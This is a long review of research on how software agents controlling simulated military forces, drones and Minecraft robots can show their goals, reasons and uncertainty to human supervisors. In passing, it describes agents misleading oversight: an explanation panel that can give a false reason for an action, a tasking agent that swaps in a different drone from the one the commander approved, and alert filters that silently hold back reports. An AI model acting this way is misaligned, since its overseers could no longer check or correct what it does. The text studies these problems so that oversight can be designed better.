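An experienced human subordinate fills in what an order leaves out. If a commander tells a platoon leader to watch the north side of a compound, the platoon leader chooses the route and the vehicle and knows roughly what to report. A robot needs someone to specify all of this. CIANC3 used three software agents to fill in these details, modelled on the work of a commander's staff. The tasking agent turned the commander's intent into assignments, the coordinating agent sent the vehicles detailed instructions and tracked whether they completed them, and the monitoring agent collected the vehicles' reports.

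All three were Soar programs, and they exchanged messages in a formal language that included obligations. The expression (OBLIGATED x y a) meant that agent x had to do action a for agent y, and that x and y then had to reach a shared belief about whether it had succeeded or failed. A coordinating agent that lost a drone therefore couldn't drop the task without reporting to the agent that had assigned it.

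The commander worked with two screens. One had a map and a window for messages. The other listed the mission's objectives, waypoints, units, and the "decision points" at which the commander had to approve the next step.

### One order down and one alert back

Suppose the commander wants a drone to watch the compound from a planned observation point. When the commander asks for units to be assigned, the tasking agent searches a directory for an available drone with a suitable sensor and proposes it. Once the commander approves, the tasking agent passes the plan to the coordinating agent, which sends the drone its movement commands. The drone flies to the point, and the monitoring agent relays back its status and sensor reports.

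The commander has made two or three clicks without choosing a drone or typing a coordinate. According to the officers' training manual, the software checked its list of available units again just before each task began to find the best one, so the drone that took off might not be the one the commander had approved.

Now suppose the enemy shoots the drone down. The message window shows that the drone came under fire from a Stinger, a shoulder-launched missile, and was destroyed. The mission plan listed the loss of any drone as one of ten events critical for the commander to hear about. Meanwhile, the coordinating agent reports the failure of the task to the tasking agent, which sends a replacement.

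The commander needs to act only if losses approach the limit (two in the manual's example) set for that objective. The software then warns the commander, who can raise the limit, move or delete the observation point, or carry on.

This saves the commander a lot of attention, because they learn of the loss and get a new drone without reading the state of either. But a careful human subordinate would probably ask what had shot down the first drone before sending another to the same place. The limit counted losses regardless of cause, so two accidents would count the same as two shootdowns by the same missile team.

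### Nine officers and a walled compound

Nine active-duty Army captains and lieutenants tried the system at Fort Knox. Each commanded a simulated company of mostly unmanned vehicles in an assault on a walled urban compound. They had to scout the compound with drones, call in artillery, breach the wall and send in the assault force. Each officer did the mission twice.

Three of the officers worked alone and thought aloud, describing what they were looking at and trying to do, so that the evaluators could see where they became confused. Two more worked alone and answered questions about the situation. The other four worked in pairs and then took part in a group discussion.

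All but one of the officers completed the mission, and the evaluators thought the exception had struggled more with tactics than with the interface. But the mission was an easy test, because the enemy stayed in fixed defensive positions and the developers had written the plan in advance. A helper also worked the mouse and keyboard so that the officers did not have to learn the controls. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that an officer could give the helper one job and start thinking about the next, which a commander working alone could not do. No one tried the mission without the agents, so the result does not show how much they helped.

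To measure situation awareness, the evaluators paused the simulation, blanked the screens and asked the two officers questions. The officers answered 10 of 16 correctly. They got six of eight right in the first round, held straight after the briefing and training and before the mission began, and four of eight in the second, about seven minutes into the mission. The drop may mean little, because there were only two officers and the questions differed between rounds. But only the second round could indicate whether the software was keeping them informed during the fighting.

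In that round, both officers correctly identified the most dangerous enemy. One did not know which friendly forces were under fire, and the other did not know which enemy positions the drones were watching. Neither knew how many casualties the company had suffered.

Wood and colleagues attribute the mistake about casualties to the display, which showed losses only when the user selected units one at a time. The list of critical events may also have contributed, because it called for an alert only when a friendly unit's status fell below 50 per cent. A platoon could therefore lose a third of its strength without triggering an alert, and an officer who relied on the alerts might have assumed that losses were light.

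The questions covered the battlefield and the forces on it, but not why the tasking agent had chosen a particular drone or what it would do if that drone were lost. In Endsley's terms, the test measured the officers' awareness of the task but not of their artificial teammates.

### What the officers wanted to see

The officers liked the general idea. Their median rating across 31 questions was 6 out of 7, and most wanted more automation, such as help with planning routes, resupply and reports to headquarters. One said the list of objectives and decision points resembled the notes he kept on a pad strapped to his thigh. They rated flexibility lower, with a median of 4 and individual ratings from 1 to 6.

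Many of the complaints were about the software's choices. Some of its assignments looked wrong to the officers, and it gave no reasons for them, so the officers doubted its competence. Wood and colleagues call this "a well-deserved criticism", because the software ignored several important criteria when it assigned units. The officers also could not overrule an assignment.

The officers got around this by dragging observation points across the map, since the drone assigned to a point followed it. The developers had expected officers to place each point once, but most kept moving the points to steer the drones by hand. The officers liked this feature a great deal, even though it gave them back some of the work that the assistant was supposed to take over.

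Almost half the officers wanted to see the raw sensor reports behind the map, partly because they did not trust the combined picture. They did not know that the map showed the simulation's true data, including every enemy unit, and so was exactly right. Their wish to check was sensible, because a badly wrong map would have looked just as tidy.

The officers also wanted to know each drone's fuel, payload and default reaction to a threat, such as fleeing, evading or engaging. The default reaction is part of the agent's mental state. The assistant had reduced the need to watch every drone, but the officers still wanted to be able to look at one when it mattered.

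In the group discussion, officers suggested using such software as a "sanity check" to look for mistakes in their own decisions after several days of fighting with little sleep. They still wanted to make the final decision, and they wanted the software to explain itself when asked.

Wood and colleagues required future systems to provide explanations and a way to overrule the software. Soar Technology already had some of the necessary technology in its explanation panel for TacAir-Soar. The CIANC3 agents were also Soar programs, so a similar panel could have shown an officer why the tasking agent preferred one drone to another.

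### One interface for many simulators

Operators of computer-generated forces also face different menus and commands in every simulation, so someone who has learned to run one may have to start again with the next. The Controller's Assistant, which Stensrud and colleagues described in 2008, was meant to give an air controller one way of talking to all the simulations.

It turned the controller's spoken orders into commands for the High Level Architecture, a standard for connecting simulations, and reported back aloud when military procedure called for it. Unlike SoarSpeak, it was also intended for simpler forces that could not interpret radio messages themselves.

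Stensrud and colleagues write that the assistant would enhance the "apparent capabilities" of existing forces. Because these capabilities are only apparent, a display of a force's mental state may not explain what the force did. For example, a simple simulated fighter might accept only a heading, a speed and an altitude. If an assistant broke the order "intercept" into a series of headings and replied over the radio, the controller would seem to be talking to a competent pilot, but the fighter would have no goal of intercepting anything. A display of its mental state would show only the next heading, and the reason for the turn would be in the assistant.

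An acknowledgement from an assistant might mean only that the assistant has understood the order. The controller would still need to know whether the agent flying the aircraft had accepted it. The TacAir-Soar wingman at COYOTE answered "Roger" and kept flying straight, but that reply at least came from the agent flying the aircraft.

Taylor and Stensrud presented a more general version in 2011, in which operators gave commands and received feedback in natural terms. Their results came from early trials meant to guide the design. They report that the interface showed potential for "significantly reducing the workload" of operators, but their summary gives no figures, so readers can't tell from it how much effort the interface saved or whether operators missed anything as a result.

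The company then applied the design to unmanned vehicles. *A Multi-Modal Intelligent User Interface for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Platforms* (Taylor, Frederiksen and colleagues, 2012) describes the Smart Interaction Device, which accepts speech, gestures and sketches. It asks clarifying questions when needed, translates the user's instructions into the vehicle's own commands, and reports progress and problems. For a later version, described in *Multi-modal interaction for UAS control* (2015), Taylor, Purman and colleagues first studied how operators would like to give orders to unmanned aircraft if they did not have to use menus, then built a system that let people speak and draw on a map.

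A clarifying question fills in a missing detail and also shows the operator how the software has interpreted the order. If an operator says "watch the bridge" and the software asks which of two bridges they mean, the operator learns that the order was ambiguous. But the software asks only when it detects an ambiguity. If it has data on only one bridge and the operator means another, it may send the aircraft to the wrong place without asking. If the software marked the chosen bridge on the map before the aircraft left, the operator would have a chance to notice the mistake.

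### Does it reduce the work?

The case for an assistant depends largely on whether it reduces workload, and there is little evidence on that. Wood and Zaientz wrote in 2004, while CIANC3 was still under way, that results so far suggested it would significantly reduce the effort of control. The later evaluation with officers did not measure workload. It also left out one of a commander's most demanding jobs, talking by radio to superiors and neighbouring units, and several officers said this omission made the system hard to judge.

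The saving may not be automatic. In *Paying Attention to the Man behind the Curtain*, Cummings and Thornburg (2011) warn that giving the people who supervise electricity networks more automation, including software that processes data before an operator sees it, "won't necessarily reduce operators' workload". DeKoven and Murphy write in *A Framework for Supporting Teamwork between Humans and Autonomous Systems* that greater autonomy in unmanned vehicles can even increase the operator's mental effort. They add that when the operator needs to know what the system is doing and why, the extra effort can reduce trust until people stop using the system.

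An assistant that gives orders saves the operator the work of composing them but adds the work of checking them. Whether the operator benefits depends on how often the orders are wrong and how easily the operator can spot the errors. The operator can check a routine flight to an observation point with a glance at the map, but checking the choice of which platoon should enter a building may take as long as making the decision.

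### What the filter leaves out

CIANC3's designers intended the monitoring agent to protect the commander from too much information. In one of their examples, a commander dealing with an ambush does not need to hear that another unit's status is still "Okay". The software would store such reports for later and bring urgent ones forward. The prototype's monitoring agent did little more than request status messages and pass them on, so the officers experienced filtering mainly through the list of ten critical events, which they had on paper but not on the screen.

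Filtering of this kind is a judgement about what matters, and the operator sees only the reports that get through. An unnecessary alert is annoying, but the operator can recognise it as a mistake, whereas nothing on the screen shows that the software has wrongly held back a report. An operator could use an assistant for weeks and find every alert useful without knowing how much it had missed.

Silence is especially hard to interpret. Suppose an assistant reports only changes in status, and it has reported nothing about one of a dozen drones for ten minutes. The drone may be on station with nothing to report, or its radio may have failed. It may also be circling the wrong building, with a status that is still "on station" because its software registers it as being in the right place. The assistant could detect the radio failure by checking when the last message arrived, but to detect the wrong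 building it would have to compare the drone's position with the original order.

The problem becomes harder if the filter adapts to the user. BINAH was meant to choose what to show according to the user's task, the decisions they faced and their mental readiness. CIANC3's successor, the Intelligent Control Framework, inferred what the user was trying to do by comparing their actions in the interface with a model of possible tasks, then adjusted how much the software should do by itself. DeKoven and Murphy argue that members of a team must know "what not to make observable", so that they do not overwhelm one another.

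That is good advice, but it makes what the operator sees depend on the software's estimate of what they are doing. If the software classifies a commander as busy with an ambush when they are only looking at that part of the map, it may hold back a report they would have wanted. The same event might also produce an alert at one time but not at another. A fixed list of events to report is cruder, but operators can learn what it leaves out. A commander who knows that the software reports a unit only when it falls below half strength can ask about smaller losses.

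Because a simulation records everything that happens, the exercise staff can compare the record with the alerts after a run and count the important events that the filter failed to report to the operator. The CIANC3 evaluation did not include such a count. If the staff found that a drone had spent six minutes over the wrong building without an alert, the developers could add a check on its position before the next exercise.

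## Experiments on how much an agent should show its supervisor

CIANC3's developers used their own judgement to choose the ten events that a commander needed to hear about. In 2014, researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and their university partners began testing how much an agent should show. They varied the information that people received about an agent and scored the decisions those people made. The agents planned missions for simulated unmanned vehicles or controlled a simulated robot, so they were similar to computer-generated forces, though none played a pilot or soldier in a training exercise. Several of the experiments counted how often people caught an agent's mistakes, which developers of the earlier displays had rarely done.

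### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed the model behind most of this work, usually shortened to SAT. It sorts what an interface can reveal about an agent into three levels, patterned on Endsley's levels of situation awareness:

- Level 1 is what the agent is doing: its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
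- Level 2 is why: its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account, such as low fuel or a no-fly zone.
- Level 3 is what the agent expects to happen: the predicted outcome, the chance of success, and how uncertain the prediction is.

Unlike Endsley's levels, these need not build on one another. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result, not the reasoning.

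The border between the first two levels is open to dispute. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (2022) moves goals to level 2, because a goal can explain an action. A simulated pilot's goal stack fits both schemes, because "intercept" describes what the pilot is doing and also explains why the pilot is turning.

Level 1 is the easiest to draw. A map can show the route an agent proposes, and in one prototype the route was a dashed line that became solid when the operator approved it. Level 2 is harder because many reasons, such as a drone lacking the right sensor, are not tied to a location that can be marked on a map like a no-fly zone. Chen and colleagues describe a design that changes the vehicles' icons. A vehicle's icon is larger if it could reach the target sooner, and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle's equipment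 suits the task. An operator could then see at a glance why the agent had not chosen the nearest vehicle.

The same designers drew fuel as a grid of blocks, coloured by the part of the plan that would use them, with a red line at the point where the vehicle had to refuel. If a new plan would take the vehicle below the line, the blocks beyond it turned red. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) includes a graph of the "Pareto frontier" among its level 2 displays. This is the set of plans for which any gain in one respect, such as speed, means a loss in another, such as safety. The paper's level 3 examples include a forecast of a vehicle's battery charge.

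Chen and colleagues also set out how to score an operator's response. They count right and wrong acceptances and rejections, and a further error in which the operator replaces a bad plan with another bad one. They warn against expecting transparency to increase trust, since an operator who sees more of an unreliable agent should trust it less.

### Choosing between two plans

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known test of the model. People directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles with the help of a planning agent, which recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for every mission. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

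Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the basic plan, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third also added its predictions and their uncertainty. The displays used text, the appearance of the vehicles on the map, and a pie chart. Performance improved as the display showed more. With the fullest display, participants were best at accepting the agent's good recommendations and at rejecting its bad ones. They also trusted the agent more and found the system more usable. Neither workload nor response time increased.

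Showing an agent's reasons is particularly useful when the operator knows something the agent doesn't. Suppose the agent recommends a drone because it would arrive first, but the commander has just said that staying hidden matters more than speed. An operator who sees only the recommendation has to guess whether the agent took this into account. If the display gives speed as the reason, the operator can see that the agent didn't.

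Mercado and colleagues introduced predictions and uncertainty together, so they could not tell which had helped. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues separated the two in a follow-up, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020), using a similar task in which an agent helped to defend a base. All their displays included reasoning; one added predictions, and another added both predictions and uncertainty. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of the laboratory's main projects, people again performed best with the fullest display and reported no extra workload, but this time they took longer to respond.

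Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence research agency, points out that uncertainty information lowered usability ratings in the follow-up, although the fullest display had raised them in the original experiment. A developer who chose between displays by user preference might have rejected the one that produced the best decisions.

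### Watching a robot that acts by itself

The Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for an infantry squad, was closer to an intelligent force because it acted without waiting for approval. It decided whether to keep moving, go around an obstacle or seek cover, and it weighed the mission against the need to save resources for later.

In the main experiment, people watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of the robot on a separate display. Everyone used four versions of the display, in varying order. The basic version showed the robot's location, goal and resources, what it had perceived around it, and what it inferred its human teammates were doing. The second added the main "motivator" behind its current action, such as saving time. The third added its predictions, including the resources it expected to use and when it would arrive.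 The fourth added uncertainty, drawn as a halo around the icons of things the robot had perceived.

The experimenters tested people's awareness with questions about the robot. People predicted its future state better with the third display than with the simpler two. They also understood its reasons better with the third display than with the second, although both showed the motivator. Perhaps a motive such as "save time" is easier to understand beside a forecast of the time saved. Trust was also highest with the third display. The choice of display had modest effects, accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in understanding and about 10 per cent of the variation in trust. Workload did not differ between displays.

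The halo did not improve awareness further, and trust fell slightly, though the drop could easily be due to chance. This seems to conflict with the base defence result, but the tasks were different. Someone choosing between two plans can use the uncertainty of each to decide. People watching the mule had no such choice, so the halo gave them extra information they could not act on.

The part of this display most relevant to simulated forces may be the robot's view of its teammates. If the robot thinks the squad is resting when the squad is actually taking cover, an observer can see the error before it leads to a bad decision. The observer also needs a way to correct the robot, so the developers planned controls that would let a person change the priority of its constraints, and they revised the SAT model to cover information flowing in both directions. In one of their examples, an agent reports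 that it based a plan on three constraints, and the operator, who knows that the third no longer applies, tells it to plan again with the other two.

### When more reasoning did not help

The clearest evidence against showing a supervisor everything comes from two experiments with RoboLeader, an agent that managed a convoy of one crewed vehicle, one drone and one ground robot. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) asked people to guide the convoy through a simulated town while looking for hostile figures on the camera feeds and answering messages from a commander.

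In each of three missions, RoboLeader suggested six route changes, two of them wrong. Icons on the map and messages from the commander gave everyone enough information to spot the wrong suggestions. The first experiment split 60 people into three equal groups. One group saw only the suggestion. Another also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog ahead. The third saw both, plus the age of the report behind the reason, such as one hour. The second experiment repeated this design with another 60 people, but the map also showed hazards on the suggested route, and the reasons covered both routes in more detail.

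The table converts the average results into percentages. Trust scores could range from 12 to 84.

| | Suggestion only | With reason | With reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment: hazards shown on current route only** | | | |
| Bad suggestions rejected | 46% | 81% | 56% |
| Good suggestions accepted | 93% | 91% | 94% |
| Trust score | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Average decision time | 7.6 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 8.1 seconds |
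| **Second experiment: hazards shown on both routes** | | | |
| Bad suggestions rejected | 83% | 85% | 75% |
| Good suggestions accepted | 69% | 68% | 74% |
| Trust score | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Average decision time | 10.9 seconds | 12.5 seconds | 12.5 seconds |

In the first experiment, a few words of explanation greatly increased the share of bad suggestions that people rejected and barely changed how often they accepted good ones. Adding the age of the report undid most of the gain. Wright and colleagues think this happened because the age was ambiguous. An hour-old report of fog may be out of date, or the fog may still be there, and participants had no rule for deciding which. Many of them deferred to the agent when unsure.

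A designer could easily make the same mistake with a simulated pilot by marking a contact as "last seen 40 seconds ago", which seems helpful but leaves the operator to work out how far the aircraft could have flown since. A circle around the contact would show that distance directly.

The people who made the best decisions in the first experiment trusted RoboLeader least. Those who saw the age of the reports trusted it most, although they accepted nearly half of its bad suggestions. This group also noticed the most around the convoy. Wright and colleagues suspect that they left the route to the agent and watched the surroundings instead. Their display would therefore have come out ahead on a test of general awareness, even though it led to worse decisions.

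In the second experiment, reasons made no significant difference to either kind of decision. The extra information on the map seems to have mattered more. Among people who saw no reasons, those with the fuller map rejected far more of the bad suggestions than those in the first experiment, but also far more of the good ones. These differences nearly cancelled out in the total score, which was 13.2 correct decisions out of 18, compared with 14.1 in the first experiment. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 12.

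### Ways of showing uncertainty

People read probabilities badly, so showing an agent's confidence as an exact probability can mislead them. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a rise in the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the same change expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks like a fivefold improvement.

They found no agreement in the research on the best format but drew some general advice from it. Ranges and graphics are usually easier to use than single numbers, and operators need training to interpret extreme values. They also recommend describing military outcomes by the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, since people facing a loss tend to gamble to avoid it. However, someone checking an agent for failures may need to see failure described plainly.

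Colour is a simple alternative. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which green, yellow and red showed the reliability of each piece of information behind an agent's advice. When the task was demanding, performance dropped less for people with this aid than for people without it. A more ambitious design combined five kinds of evidence about risk and trust in a single icon. Chen and colleagues doubted that users could remember all its combinations, and noted that two quite different situations might produce nearly identical icons.

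### Does the level matter?

The SAT experiments mostly added one level on top of another, so they provide little evidence of what each level does alone. Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey (2022), in *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested the levels separately with 180 people, who played an online game in which they defended cities against missiles, some of which were going to miss. An agent could aim for the players, but it made the wrong decision 20 per cent of the time. Each player saw one of six visual explanations, two for each level.

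Daronnat and colleagues concluded that level 1 explanations improved performance and level 2 explanations increased trust. The detailed results support the conclusion about trust better than the one about performance. The table compares each player's score with the explanation but without the aiming agent to the same player's score with no help. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of threatening missiles that the player hit with the share of hits that were on real threats. Trust is on a scale from 1 to 7.

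| Level | What the player saw | Change in score | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red and green shapes marking threats and non-threats | −0.04 | 3.25 |
| 1 | Numbers giving the order of priority | +0.05 | 3.72 |
| 2 | Squares that were larger for more important targets | +0.04 | 4.27 |
| 2 | Lines showing where missiles were heading | +0.04 | 4.75 |
| 3 | Lines showing the order in which the agent planned to aim | −0.08 | 4.05 |
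| 3 | A graph of how well the team was doing | +0.01 | 4.30 |

One level 1 display produced the largest improvement, while the other made players perform worse. Both level 2 displays helped. A display's design therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as its level. The plan display may have failed because it covered a fast-moving screen with lines showing the agent's intentions when the player needed to know where the missiles would land.

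When the aiming agent was present, players who saw its plan took over the controls for less time than players with most of the other displays. They relied on the agent more, but time at the controls does not show whether they left it alone when it was right or when it was wrong. The evidence on trust in the aiming agent is unreliable because the paper's results and discussion sections are inconsistent about which of two displays led to more trust. Workload and self-reported situation awareness did not differ significantly among the six displays.

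### Several drones at once

Explanations that work for one agent can burden a supervisor when several agents give them at once. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied this problem with an interface for supervising four search drones. When a drone changed its behaviour, a box opened showing its action, the reason for it and the changes to its flight. In an early trial of the design, 83 per cent of the students could not understand or check all the simultaneous events.

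The developers then shortened the explanations. A label beside the drone named the event and the drone's response, such as mist and "flying lower and slower". The full box, now with pictures from the drone's camera, opened only when the drone's confidence in its decision was low. The developers showed 90-second videos of the new interface to 78 people recruited online, who each saw one video, and to seven people with drone experience, who each saw all five.

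When two events happened together, 64 per cent of the online viewers who saw the short labels understood both, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw the full boxes. With 78 people divided among five videos, a few viewers could account for this gap. But it is consistent with the viewers' most common complaint, that things were happening too fast.

Viewers were poor at noticing when a drone was wrong. In one video, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to track it. Online viewers answered 23 per cent of the questions about the mission correctly, compared with 62.5 per cent for a video in which a drone correctly recognised mist. Five of the seven experienced viewers also believed that the object was a person. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more inclined to accept the drones' mistakes. Their experiment cannot establish this, because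 every viewer saw some form of explanation. It does show that explanations did not prevent viewers from accepting a mistake, even when the drone's own video was on the screen and showed that the drone was wrong.

Opening the full box only for doubtful decisions saves attention, but it hides the mistakes a drone makes with high confidence. In one video, a drone wrongly detected mist with high confidence, so the interface showed only the short label. Two of the seven experienced viewers noticed the error. An interface for simulated forces could instead open the box whenever the agent's beliefs differ from the true state of the simulation.

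### Does transparency add to workload?

Chen and colleagues originally expected a fuller display to increase the operator's workload, since it gives the operator more to read. They thought a display could offset some of this by calculating things for the operator, such as a plan's chance of success. Wright and colleagues also predicted that showing the agent's reasons would increase workload.

Most of the laboratory's experiments found no such increase. In the second RoboLeader experiment, average workload ratings were slightly lower when RoboLeader gave its reasons, though not significantly so. Participants' pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort, were also smaller when the reasons were shown. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, a 2025 experiment, reports that more transparency reduced perceived workload and improved both decision time and the accuracy with which people used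 the advice.

Helldin and colleagues, however, found in 2014 that showing the accuracy and uncertainty of an automated target classifier improved people's decisions but slowed them down and increased their workload. SAFE-AI's developers warn that excessive or irrelevant information can also slow people down and increase their workload.

Part of the disagreement may come from how much time people had. RoboLeader's users had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, after which the simulation paused until they decided, so reading a reason took no time away from their other tasks. The drone videos did not pause. Median workload was 66 and 72.5 for the two videos with one event. For the two in which separate drones reported mist and a person, it was 86 with short explanations and 84.5 with detailed ones. The number of things to check seems to have made the task hard more than the number of words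 did. In a fifth video, viewers could follow two events without looking back and forth between the map and the camera feeds, and the median was 74.

Low workload ratings can also be misleading, because a person who stops checking an agent has less to do and may report an easier task. A low rating is a good result only if the person still catches the agent's mistakes.

### What the pooled evidence adds

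Reviewers have tried to settle these disagreements by combining studies. Bhaskara found that showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but that adding more information sometimes reduced it. Results for trust were inconsistent even within one laboratory. In Mercado's experiment, trust rose only when the display included uncertainty, whereas in an early study of the robotic mule, trust rose when the display included reasoning, and adding uncertainty did not raise it further.

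Rajabiyazdi, who studied automation transparency at the University of Toronto, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency could still affect performance, because an average over useful and harmful displays can be close to zero, and the missile game alone contained both kinds. Other narrative and statistical reviews have linked transparency to more accurate use of automation, with no increase in time or perceived workload.

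Two more recent meta-analyses address related questions. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combines 87 studies and finds a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. This only indirectly supports the idea that a display that improves awareness should also improve decisions, since the RoboLeader users who noticed most around them did not choose the best routes. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pools studies of adaptive automation, in which people and software exchange tasks as conditions change. Adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. These gains came from dividing the work differently, so they cannot be credited to showing people more about the agent.

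### From planning aids to simulated forces

The results from planning aids apply best where the supervisor knows something the agent does not. Exercise staff usually do, because they know the purpose of the exercise and can see where every aircraft really is. If a display shows that a simulated pilot is attacking because it believes a contact is hostile, the staff can check that belief, much as Mercado's participants could check a plan against the commander's intent.

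Other features of the experiments made the supervisor's job easier than it would be in an exercise. A planning aid announces each decision and waits for an answer, whereas a simulated pilot turns without asking, and the operator has to notice the turn before deciding whether to accept it. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, point out that robots given goals instead of detailed instructions can behave in unexpected ways. An operator of intelligent forces therefore cannot treat every surprise as an error. The robotic mule did act without asking, but its observers answered questions about it and did not have to stop it from making a mistake.

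The planning agents also made mistakes far more often than most users would tolerate. Mercado's agent was wrong in three missions out of eight, and RoboLeader was wrong in a third of its suggestions, so participants had reason to stay alert. Simulated pilots that have passed their tests should err much less often, and people check reliable systems less. An operator who has watched fifty correct intercepts might ignore a short explanation that kept RoboLeader's users attentive for an hour and a half.

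Finally, the experimenters controlled what the agents appeared to think. RoboLeader's reasons were messages prepared for the experiment, so participants never had to judge whether the stated reason had produced the suggestion. A display of an intelligent force may give a false reason. TacAir-Soar's explanation panel could do so when its description of the pilot did not match the pilot's rules. A closer test would put one operator in charge of a dozen simulated aircraft, have a few make mistakes without warning, include some false explanations, and count how many mistakes the operator corrected in time.

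## Learned agents in Minecraft and strategy games

An agent that has learned its behaviour may have no written reasons to display. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives points for the results, and adjusts itself to score higher. In imitation learning, it adjusts itself to act as people did in recorded examples. Both methods usually produce a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that converts a description of the situation into an action. Such a network contains no goal stack that a display could copy.

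One such agent beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0 in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a DARPA contest in simulated close combat, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021). In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj and Schneider (2025) connected learned fighter pilots to VR-Forces, a widely used defence simulation tool, so that people could fight them in real time. An instructor who sees one of these pilots turn away will want to know why, as TacAir-Soar's operators did, but someone must now work out the answer from the network.

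### What can replace a goal stack

Researchers have tried several substitutes, which support different claims about the agent.

| Display | Where it comes from | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | The agent's own rules, or a simpler model fitted to imitate the network | Which conditions lead to which action | A fitted tree may disagree with the network |
| Reward bars | The agent's predictions of the points each action will earn | Why it prefers one action to another | The bars leave out what it believes about the situation |
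| Input map, or saliency map | Changes in the network's output when an input changes | Which inputs affected the decision | The map leaves out how the agent interpreted them |
| Probe | A small model that reads a chosen idea from the network's internal activity | What information the network contains | The agent may not use that information |

Some agents choose their actions partly at random, so even a perfect display would sometimes have no reason to give. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied VPT, an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build with blocks. VPT's network assigns a probability to each action, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. When the researchers put two equally attractive targets to the left and right, VPT went left in about half of roughly 100 runs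 and right in most of the others. The direction it took in any one run was a matter of chance. An operator would learn more from seeing that left and right had each been 40 per cent likely than from any explanation of the turn.

### Reading a robot's rules in Minecraft

Decision trees are the easiest of these displays to read. A tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether the human is building and how much wood is in the chest, and each path through it ends in an action. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could use such trees while working with a simulated robot in Minecraft.

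The human and the robot had to build a four-level house from 89 pieces. The robot could gather wood and stone and make some of the tools and parts, but only the human could build. They shared materials through a chest and could not talk. The robot used one decision tree to infer what the human was doing and another to choose its own next action. Each tree was two questions deep and had four possible results. The robot switched to a new action tree in each of the five phases.

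The researchers wrote these trees by hand and adjusted them after a pilot study with 30 people to make the robot cooperative. The trees stood in for ones that a machine-learning program might produce. The robot followed the tree on the screen, so the display was faithful by design. The experiments tested whether people benefit from seeing an agent's rules, but not whether anyone can turn a learned network into rules this simple.

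In the first experiment, 48 people watched three recordings of about ten minutes each. One had no explanation, one had a short status line giving the robot's current action and what it inferred about the human, and one showed the full trees with the active path highlighted. All three also showed the game from the robot's point of view. Every two minutes, the researchers blanked the display and asked three questions at each of Endsley's levels of situation awareness.

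| Level | Example of a question | Status line, compared with no explanation | Decision tree, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | How many pieces of wood are in the chest? | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 2. Comprehension | Does the robot consider how much wood is in the chest? | Better | Better |
| 3. Projection | What will the robot do after its current action? | No significant gain reported | Better |

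In a supplement, Paleja and colleagues add that people also did better at level 2 with the tree than with the status line. The lack of improvement at level 1 is unsurprising, because people could already see both players' views. The level 2 result is less impressive than it looks, because a question about what the robot considers is close to a memory test for someone who has just seen the tree. The level 3 result is more useful, because people had to apply the tree to the situation to predict the robot's next action, and a status line saying "chopping birch wood" gave them little help with that.

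### When explanations slowed the experts

Better awareness did not always lead to better teamwork. For the second experiment, Paleja and colleagues recruited 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience. Each built the house alone, then three more times with the robot, with a different display each time. The researchers told participants that they were meeting three different robots, although all three ran the same program. Half the participants saw only how the robot chose its own actions, and the other half also saw how it inferred theirs.

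The times for building alone fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster players experts and the other 13 novices. The novices finished the house significantly faster with the status line than with no explanation. With the full tree, they were significantly slower than with the status line and not significantly faster than with no explanation. The experts were slower with explanations than without, and slower with both of the robot's trees than with only the one for its own actions.

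Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts could already predict fairly well what a cooperative robot would do, so reading about it took more time than it saved. This fits the results, but the evidence is weak. The researchers split the participants after looking at the data, the groups were small, and many of the differences only just reached significance. The robot was also designed to be helpful, so participants had few serious mistakes to catch. An expert lost nothing by ignoring the display, which would not be true of an instructor supervising a pilot that sometimes attacked its own side.

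A designer who relied on participants' opinions would have chosen the wrong display. Participants as a whole rated the robot with the full tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot with no explanation, even though the tree helped neither group build faster. Their workload ratings did not differ significantly between displays.

### Predicted points and important inputs

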